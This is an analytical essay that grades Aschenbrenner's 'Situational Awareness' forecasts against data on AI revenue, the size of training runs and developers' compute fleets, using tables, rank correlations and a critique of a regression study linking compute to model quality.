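So no company is known to have reached $100 billion by mid-2026, though the two together had passed it by August. Aschenbrenner meant a company like Google or Microsoft, and it's hard to tell how much of their revenue comes from AI, because someone who buys an office subscription with an AI assistant may be paying mainly for the word processor.

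Aschenbrenner's milestone was also more ambitious than the trend he based it on. Doubling every six months would have taken OpenAI's run rate from $2 billion in February 2024 to $64 billion in August 2026. Anthropic was slightly above that level, if the Reuters figure is right, and OpenAI was below it. The extrapolation was fairly good, but his forecast missed because he rounded up along the way.

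### How earlier scorecards graded the forecasts

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, describes two of several earlier attempts to check *Situational Awareness* against events. Nathan Delisle went through the calculations one by one in June 2025 and found that they were "roughly supported". Individual models were up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend for computing power, a margin equal to a year of the growth that Aschenbrenner predicted.

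Jamie Harris covered more of the essay in March 2026, including its claims about politics and China. His most generous estimate of AI revenue was about $60 billion, which was below the forecast but within a factor of two of it, with three months left before the deadline. He also thought that models had done as well on tests as Aschenbrenner expected, but without the shocking leap in ability that Aschenbrenner had described.

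The June 2026 post rated three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment was the clearest success, because it had run ahead of the forecast. The post listed this under progress "toward trillion-dollar scale", which combines total investment with the size of the largest cluster. The two have to be graded separately, because companies can spend a trillion dollars across many sites without any single site costing close to that much.

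The author also stated in advance what would change each grade. The prediction about scaling would be wrong if the next generation of frontier models fell more than an order of magnitude below the trend, or if a major lab publicly gave up on scaling. An order of magnitude is two years of growth, so a forecast could be well over a year late and still pass. Other reasons to treat the scorecard with care are that the author used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research and drafting, and runs a website that tracks the same predictions.

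The commenters argued mostly about the one prediction graded as wrong, that open-weight models would fall far behind. One said it was wrong, but not clearly so, because the best models were still proprietary and investors were paying heavily for them. The author agreed that it was close. Readers of Harris's evaluation had disagreed over the related question of whether cheap, widely available AI would make a large compute lead less valuable.

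*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reached a similar verdict in 2026. It found substantial support for his forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but most of his political forecasts had not come true or had gone the other way. It also questioned how difficult the successful forecasts had been, since anyone who read SemiAnalysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of them. AMD had already forecast a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that this implied total AI spending of more than $700 billion.

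## How much of the new capacity went into single training runs?

Training runs have grown more slowly than the sites that could hold them. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, the largest site grew from about 300,000 H100-equivalents to 1.1 million. xAI trained Grok 4, released at the start of that period, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on probably a little over 250,000. Developers used most of their compute for other things, mainly experiments and serving users.

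### The largest known runs

GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and Grok 4 about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 25 times as much. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so training compute grew about fourfold a year between them, a little below Epoch AI's fivefold average since 2020.

| Model | Release | Chips in the training run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 25,000 A100s for 90–100 days | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
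| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | roughly 1–6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | not disclosed | perhaps 1 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwells | no published estimate |

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is calculated from Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size and run length, assuming that each H100 does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The GPT-5 figure is based on the estimate that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute.

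These ranges cast doubt on the figure of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for GPT-4.5 in the dataset that Mertens and colleagues used. Even 100,000 H100s running at their full 16-bit speed for 165 days would perform only $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP.

When the developer of a closed model discloses too little about its hardware or the model, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred the training compute from benchmark scores. Using those estimates to test whether more compute leads to better scores would be circular.

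No frontier model of 2026 has an established public estimate of its training compute. Epoch AI noted in May that it had little data on closed models after early 2025, and in September it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever and said the run used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) adds that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells.

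Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200, one of the Grace Blackwell chips, as 2.53 H100s, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s. OpenAI hasn't said how long Astra's training run took. At the speed assumed for GPT-4.5, two months would come to about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and six months to $1.6 \times 10^{27}$. Lower-precision arithmetic could double either figure. Astra may therefore have used anywhere from about as much compute as Grok 4 to several times more.

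### What the forecasts required

At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, an H100 achieves about 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. If it rents for $2 an hour, a run the size of Grok 4's costs

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times \$2 \approx \$0.7 \text{ billion}$$

At 25% of peak speed, the cost would be $1.1 billion. Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is about $500 million. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the costliest run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, but still only hundreds of millions of dollars.

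Dario Amodei expected training costs of $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026, and later said the scale might pass $10 billion in 2026. At the prices above, $10 billion would buy 14 runs the size of Grok 4's. Astra would have cost between $0.7 billion and $2.2 billion if it ran for two to six months. Amodei's forecast looks too high by a factor of at least two, and probably more, if he meant the cost of a single run, but much more accurate if he meant the cost of a cluster.

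The largest sites could have held much bigger runs. In 90 days, a cluster of a million H100-equivalents could do

$$10^6 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is six times the size of Grok 4's run and about where fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have put the record in September 2026. Romeo Dean's forecast for AI 2027 was higher, with a run of $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by February 2026. The largest run known at that date was an eighth as large, so the forecast missed by the one-third standard used for the others. A developer could have done a larger run in secret, but it would have had to give up a huge amount of capacity for months.

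### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a developer choosing a smaller training run even as it gained more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

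New methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the developer could get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and no increase in post-training spending. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks, and it leaves out the cost of the experiments needed to develop the new methods.

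OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more high-quality training problems and more experiments, which are slow and expensive on a large model. The company was also under pressure to release something. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster.

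Large models also cost more to serve. *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes, lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.5 as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a cheaper one.

If GPT-5 had continued the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pre-training would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 386,000 H100s, would have needed 75 days for that run, leaving none for customers or research. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had more than four times as much computing power and could have done the same run in under three weeks. OpenAI was therefore short of compute when it was planning GPT-5, but only temporarily.

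Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. The very largest runs grew much faster, so most of the best models no longer came from the largest runs.

### Where the rest of the compute went

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024: the $5 billion for research and development, plus $1.8 billion for inference, which means running finished models for users. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last three months of the year. The final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about 7% of the total. Those runs produced GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, an early version of o3, the video generator Sora Turbo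 and several smaller models.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, in March 2026, after both had published accounts to sell stock. Denain and Wu expected followers, who can skip many experiments, to spend a larger share on final runs. The evidence for this is weak. MiniMax fits the expectation but Zhipu AI doesn't, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without those models, its share would be at least 12.2%.

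The table measures spending rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because researchers are fixing errors or waiting between jobs. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as experiments did, 10% of the spending would pay for about 18% of the operations, which is still a small part of the total.

This may help explain why Dean's forecast for the largest run was too high. He assumed that the leading developer used 40% of its compute for training in 2024. OpenAI reported $3 billion of "training" compute that year, 44% of its total, but most of that money can't have gone to the final runs of released models.

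Serving users has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute spending, which rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the company divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year. In 2024, inference accounted for about a quarter of the spending. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown for 2025 or 2026 that separates the final training runs. If half of its planned $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs will cost a total of $2.5 billion.

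Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, most of it on research and training, according to Epoch AI. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A single $10 billion training run would have taken that quarter's entire spending.

Serving customers will probably keep competing with training for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal analysis in which demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing only three- to fourfold. A developer that sets aside a gigawatt site for a three-month training run must therefore turn away revenue that it needs to pay for the next site.

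### Why the best model needn't come from the largest site

The case for one enormous site is strongest for pre-training. All the chips adjust the same parameters, so they must combine their results after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one set of adjustments takes up 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Sending that between cities in one second would take a connection of about 13 terabits per second.

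Reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the newer post-training, is easier to spread across sites. Copies of the model attempt problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Most of the work is inference, which each copy can do on a small group of chips. A 50,000-token attempt is only a few hundred kilobytes of text. The copies need updated parameters occasionally but don't have to exchange data after every step. A developer with several medium-sized sites can therefore use all of them.

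Inference also uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that developers get at most about 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pre-training. A run that relies on reinforcement learning can cost much more than one would expect from its FLOP count.

Synthetic data makes the size of a run even harder to define. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, at any site and months in advance. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger one. If it doesn't, a run counted as modest may depend on a very large earlier one.

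Developers can also split pre-training across clusters. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and that the company "had to go to multicluster training." Those clusters could have been on one campus, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained the model across distant sites. Epoch AI based its estimate of the cluster partly on satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona.

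OpenAI seems to have gone back to single sites once it had a large enough one. It trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. It also trained Astra at Stargate's Texas site. So location still matters for the biggest runs, but having the largest site hasn't mattered much so far. If Astra used little more than 100,000 chips, it needed about a quarter of the capacity Abilene has now. Each of the five largest sites in November 2026 could hold three runs of that size at once.

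### The case that runs will grow again

The period of small runs may already be ending. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months at that rate. After that, developers couldn't keep expanding post-training without making the whole run much larger.

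OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run supports this prediction. *GPT-6 Astra* also credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the company didn't simply replace one with the other.

Some evidence also suggests that pre-training never stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow looked at eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. Because they came out so close together, differences in method probably explain little of the difference in their scores. Extrapolating from those scores, tmychow found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. On this account, developers kept their models small because they had found cheaper ways to improve them, and will return to larger models when those methods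 get more expensive.

Better hardware could also make very large models affordable to serve. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, an online post, forecasts that the largest models will grow from about 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to perhaps 240 trillion in 2028. It calculates that a developer could serve such a model at a 70% gross margin for $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens, less than half of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5. The forecast is speculative, but if it is roughly right, serving costs will be a weaker reason to keep models small.

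The chips for larger runs are arriving. PC Gamer reports that Huang described plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. If these are also Grace Blackwells, they amount to about a million H100-equivalents, enough for the $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP run in the calculation above. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month as of December 2025. He expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Three months at that rate would be about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or 27 times Grok 4's run. Dean had forecast a run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP by March 2027, so even a developer that used the whole site would fall somewhat short of his figure and be at least a year late.

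Training runs may face limits other than chips. Epoch AI warned that developers could run short of good text for pre-training or suitable problems for reinforcement learning. Developers also can't keep making runs longer, because one that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop lengthening. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading each run over more of them, which would make the size of the largest single site matter even less.

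## Did the developers with the most compute have the best models?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the two largest fleets of chips, and they had the two best models. Anthropic was third in both. Compute and model quality matched much less closely a year earlier, and the developer with the largest single site didn't have the best model at either date. A ranking of five developers is weak evidence, so the histories of xAI, Meta and Anthropic are at least as informative.

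### Five fleets

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the five American developers that Epoch believes have the most compute. The table gives its median estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
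| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |

The evidence behind these figures varies widely in quality. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, and xAI's owner has disclosed how many chips it has at Colossus 1 and 2. Epoch AI's 2025 figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. DeepMind's figure depends on its share of Google's chips, which could be between a third and two-thirds. Meta's depends on how many of its chips it uses for frontier AI rather than for recommending posts and advertisements.

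The order of the developers by compute is therefore uncertain. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI's fleet was larger than DeepMind's at the end of 2025, and about a 70% chance that Anthropic's was larger than Meta's.

Any ranking of developers by compute for 2023 would be guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, but it has no estimates for other developers at that date. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* suggests that Meta bought around 150,000 H100s in 2023, but purchases don't show how many chips its AI researchers could use.

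### Each developer's best model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, 142.8 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 |
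| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 132.8 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.4 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.9 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, 129.1 | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.1 | Muse Spark, 155.1 |
| xAI | Grok 2, 130.8 | Grok 4, 147.4 | Grok 4, 147.4 |

These scores come from Epoch AI's data on open and closed models. Many of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. GPT-5.2 Pro's interval runs from 150 to 163 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 151 to 161, so the two were effectively tied. xAI's entry for May 2026 repeats the score of a model from July 2025. A newer Grok would change the order only if it scored above Muse Spark's 155.

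### The rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of developers and $d$ is the difference between a developer's two ranks. For the end of 2025, the calculation goes like this:

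| Developer | Rank by fleet | Rank by model | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

With only five developers, agreement this strong could still be due to chance. Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders, and if compute had nothing to do with quality, each order would be equally likely. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would then occur in 10 of the 120 orders, or 8.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would meet the threshold, at 2 in 120, or 1.7%. A forecaster who predicted a positive correlation in advance could ignore the reversed orders, which would lower the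 figure for 0.9 to 4.2%, just under the threshold.

The result also depends on which dates one compares. Developers need months to turn compute into a model, so it may be fairer to compare a developer's compute with the models it released later.

| Fleets | Models | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | End of 2024 | 0.3 |
| End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 0.6 |
| End of 2025 | End of 2025 | 0.9 |
| End of 2025 | May 2026 | 1.0 |

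The perfect match in the last row doesn't settle the question, because the four results share much of the same data and small changes move them a lot. For example, Google announced Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, and Epoch AI scored the February 2025 version at 135.9. Counting that score for 2024 would raise the first correlation from 0.3 to 0.6. If Meta actually had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, the third correlation would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

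The perfect match may not have lasted long either. In July 2026, the company Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its own index of model quality. If the other developers kept their order, that change alone would lower the correlation to 0.7. Such changes are common. The median stay at the top of the ECI has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

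A real correlation could also arise because good models bring in compute. A developer with a popular model earns more, raises more money and needs more chips to serve its users. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to run finished models, so the size of its fleet partly reflects ChatGPT's popularity. A better comparison would include only compute for research and training. Epoch AI estimates this at around 900,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI, and Alphabet's accounts weakly suggest about a million for DeepMind, so DeepMind might rank first.

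Another check is to compare growth in compute with gains in score, which removes lasting differences between the developers. During 2025, Anthropic's fleet grew 5.7-fold, OpenAI's 4.5-fold, Meta's 4-fold, Google DeepMind's 3.8-fold and xAI's 3-fold. Google DeepMind's best score rose the most, by 21 points, followed by xAI's (17), Anthropic's (16), OpenAI's (11) and Meta's (4). The rank correlation between fleet growth and score gain is −0.5. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI began the year with a reasoning model and the others caught up by developing their own. With only five developers, a new method that spreads through the industry can easily hide the effect of compute.

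### The largest site was a worse guide

At the end of 2024, xAI had the largest known site, Colossus 1, and the fourth-best model of the five developers. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used the largest site, New Carlisle, and had the third-best model. In May 2026, the largest site was either New Carlisle or Colossus 2, but OpenAI had the best model in the ECI table.

A full ranking isn't possible because there is no comparable estimate for Google's largest site. For the other four, the order in November 2026 by computing capacity was xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Comparing this with their best models in May gives

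$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)}{4 \times 15} = -0.2$$

Ranking the sites by power instead gives a rank correlation of −0.4. Neither correlation is strong evidence, because some of the chips arrived after the models were released. With only four developers, even a perfect match between the rankings would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

There is still good reason to expect a developer's total compute to predict the quality of its models better than the size of its largest cluster does. A developer can run experiments and serve customers across many sites, and it needs only one site large enough for its next big training run.

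### What xAI got from Colossus

xAI is the best test of the idea that a developer can buy its way to the front with one huge cluster. It was founded in 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes it as the only major company devoted to AI that owned most of the compute it used, before SpaceX acquired it. Its fleet was the smallest of the five, but most of its chips were at one or two sites. Grok 4's training run used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of everything xAI had at the end of 2024.

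The table shows what such large runs achieved in 2025. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are labeled speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
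| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Grok 3 scored slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week later and took about a tenth of the compute. Grok 4 did better, scoring 147.3, level with OpenAI's o3 and slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.7. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored higher and by this estimate took less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute.

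xAI went from nothing to the level of the leaders in about two years, which would have been very hard without Colossus. In that sense a big cluster worked. But the largest known training run in the world produced a tie that lasted a month, and by the end of the year xAI was about seven points behind OpenAI. It had enough compute to compete at the frontier, and too little advantage in anything else to stay there.

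By July 2026 xAI was competing partly on price. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on its index, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. The firm listed Grok 4.5 among several releases that had changed how much quality customers could get for a given price.

### Why xAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic

SpaceX agreed to the Colossus lease in May 2026. The lease costs Anthropic $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on compute in all of 2025. SpaceX then agreed to rent another 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October, and made a deal with the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Together the three deals are worth almost $28 billion a year.

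This may mean that xAI lacked something other than compute. It had twice built the world's largest AI site, and its competitors could apparently earn more from the chips than it could. A company convinced that the biggest cluster would win the race to AGI would also be reluctant to rent chips to two of its strongest rivals.

The opposite reading is that compute was so valuable that even a leading developer would pay a competitor for it. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's rapid growth had greatly increased its need for computing power. The prices support this. If Google's 110,000 chips are Nvidia Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s and Google is paying

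$$\frac{\$920\text{ million}}{280{,}000 \times 730 \text{ hours}} \approx \$4.50$$

per H100-equivalent per hour. In August 2025, long-term contracts typically cost $1.30 to $1.60.

The second reading explains the price better, and the first explains why xAI was the seller. But the lease is better evidence about the business of running models than about how to improve them. Anthropic needed chips because its customers were using Claude so heavily, and it could have needed them just as much even if compute did little for model quality.

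xAI hadn't given up on large clusters either. Epoch AI estimates that it still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, after the Anthropic lease, or nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. The Google deal will take away a quarter of those, but SpaceX is also expanding Colossus 2. If xAI uses the site for a much larger training run and the resulting model is still behind, that will be stronger evidence against the forecast than the lease.

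### How Meta fell behind and caught up

Meta is the clearest case of a company with plenty of compute and a poor model. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and its AI lab could use around a million. Yet its best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.1, slightly below the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Maverick's training run was small, so this doesn't show that a large run failed. It took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a seventeenth as much as Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B the year before and less than a two-hundredth as much as Grok 4. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s by late 2024 and said it would use it for frontier models. But its largest disclosed run of 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, and Meta never released the model. Meta's case suggests that a developer with many chips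 won't necessarily use them for a large run, but we can learn little from it about what such a run would have achieved.

Meta responded by spending on people and chips. It paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, recruited heavily from rivals, and reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher." In April 2026 the lab released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1, 22 points above Maverick. It was about one point behind the best models from Google and Anthropic, and four behind OpenAI's.

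Meta's lab had about four times as many chips at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but it also changed its researchers during that time. The new staff and methods probably account for much of Meta's recovery, since it already had far more than enough compute for a better model than Maverick. Supporters of the compute view can still point to the extra chips and argue that few other companies could have recovered so fast. Nobody outside Meta can separate the effect of the chips from that of the new staff and methods.

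### Anthropic's models and compute rose together

Anthropic spent less on compute than OpenAI and presented this as prudence. In December 2025, Amodei said that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reported that OpenAI was using the difference as a selling point. Kim thought Anthropic had underestimated demand and would probably suffer for it. But in April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending was reducing demand for its shares.

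The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic has narrowed in both compute and model quality. OpenAI had about 1.8 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as much at the end of 2025. Over the same year, OpenAI's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shrank from 8.5 points to 4.3. By May 2026 it was 3.2 points, and by July Anthropic was slightly ahead on a different index, from Artificial Analysis.

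This fits the idea that compute improves models, but Anthropic's finances suggest that good models also helped it get compute. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for its coding tools. Its big new cloud deals came in April and the Colossus lease in May. Anthropic's models were good enough to attract customers while it still had the smaller fleet, and the revenue then helped it get more chips.

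Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, close to the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing faster than OpenAI's, Anthropic could catch up much sooner than their 2025 totals would suggest.

### What a comparison of 809 models adds

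Mertens and colleagues compare 809 individual models released between October 2022 and March 2025, so their study doesn't depend on five companies. They convert the effects of release period, developer and individual model into equivalent amounts of compute. An effect of $v$ on the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{v/0.79}$, where 0.79 is the regression's coefficient for compute.

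| Difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gained across the field between the first and last periods | 7.5 |
| Efficiency of the best developer compared with a typical small one | 61 |
| Efficiency of models at the 90th percentile compared with the 10th, for the same developer and period | 41 |
| Compute of models at the 95th percentile compared with the 5th | 1,321 |
| Compute of the best model in the last period compared with the first | about 5,000 |

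The factor of 61 is Nvidia's, with Microsoft just behind, and both companies mostly made small models. For the five developers in this section, the multipliers range from about 5 for Meta to 13 for xAI, a difference of less than a factor of three. Models from a single company can differ much more than that, which fits Meta's experience of producing both a weak model and a strong one.

The claim that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from comparing the best model at the start, Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that more compute added 2.9, progress across the field added 0.7 and the developer added 0.3, while 1.3 was lost because GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected from its developer's other models. They calculate that compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2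 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

That comparison mainly explains why models improved over two years. The share of variation in scores that compute explains is more relevant to whether a developer with more compute has a better model than its rivals. That share is 32% among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Extra compute also helped larger models less. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 61%, compared with 69% in the full sample.

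The compute figures are the weakest part of the study. Mertens and colleagues took their estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, including the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5, which is ten times Epoch AI's estimate. With Epoch AI's figure and the same regression coefficient, compute would still be the main cause, contributing about +2.1 of the 2.5.

The study found similar results without those 16 models, but its compute figure for the best remaining model, DeepSeek-V3, looks badly wrong. The study uses the approximation $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The study's figure of about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP matches the full number of parameters, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ matches the number in use.

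Correcting this one figure changes the result considerably. The score rose from 30.2% to 73.2%, or by 1.8 in log-odds. With the study's coefficient and Epoch AI's figure, compute would explain about 0.5 of that, or little more than a quarter. A proper correction would require re-estimating the whole regression, because other models with the same design may have the same problem. It might also change DeepSeek's efficiency multiplier of 2.3, the lowest of any major developer in the study.

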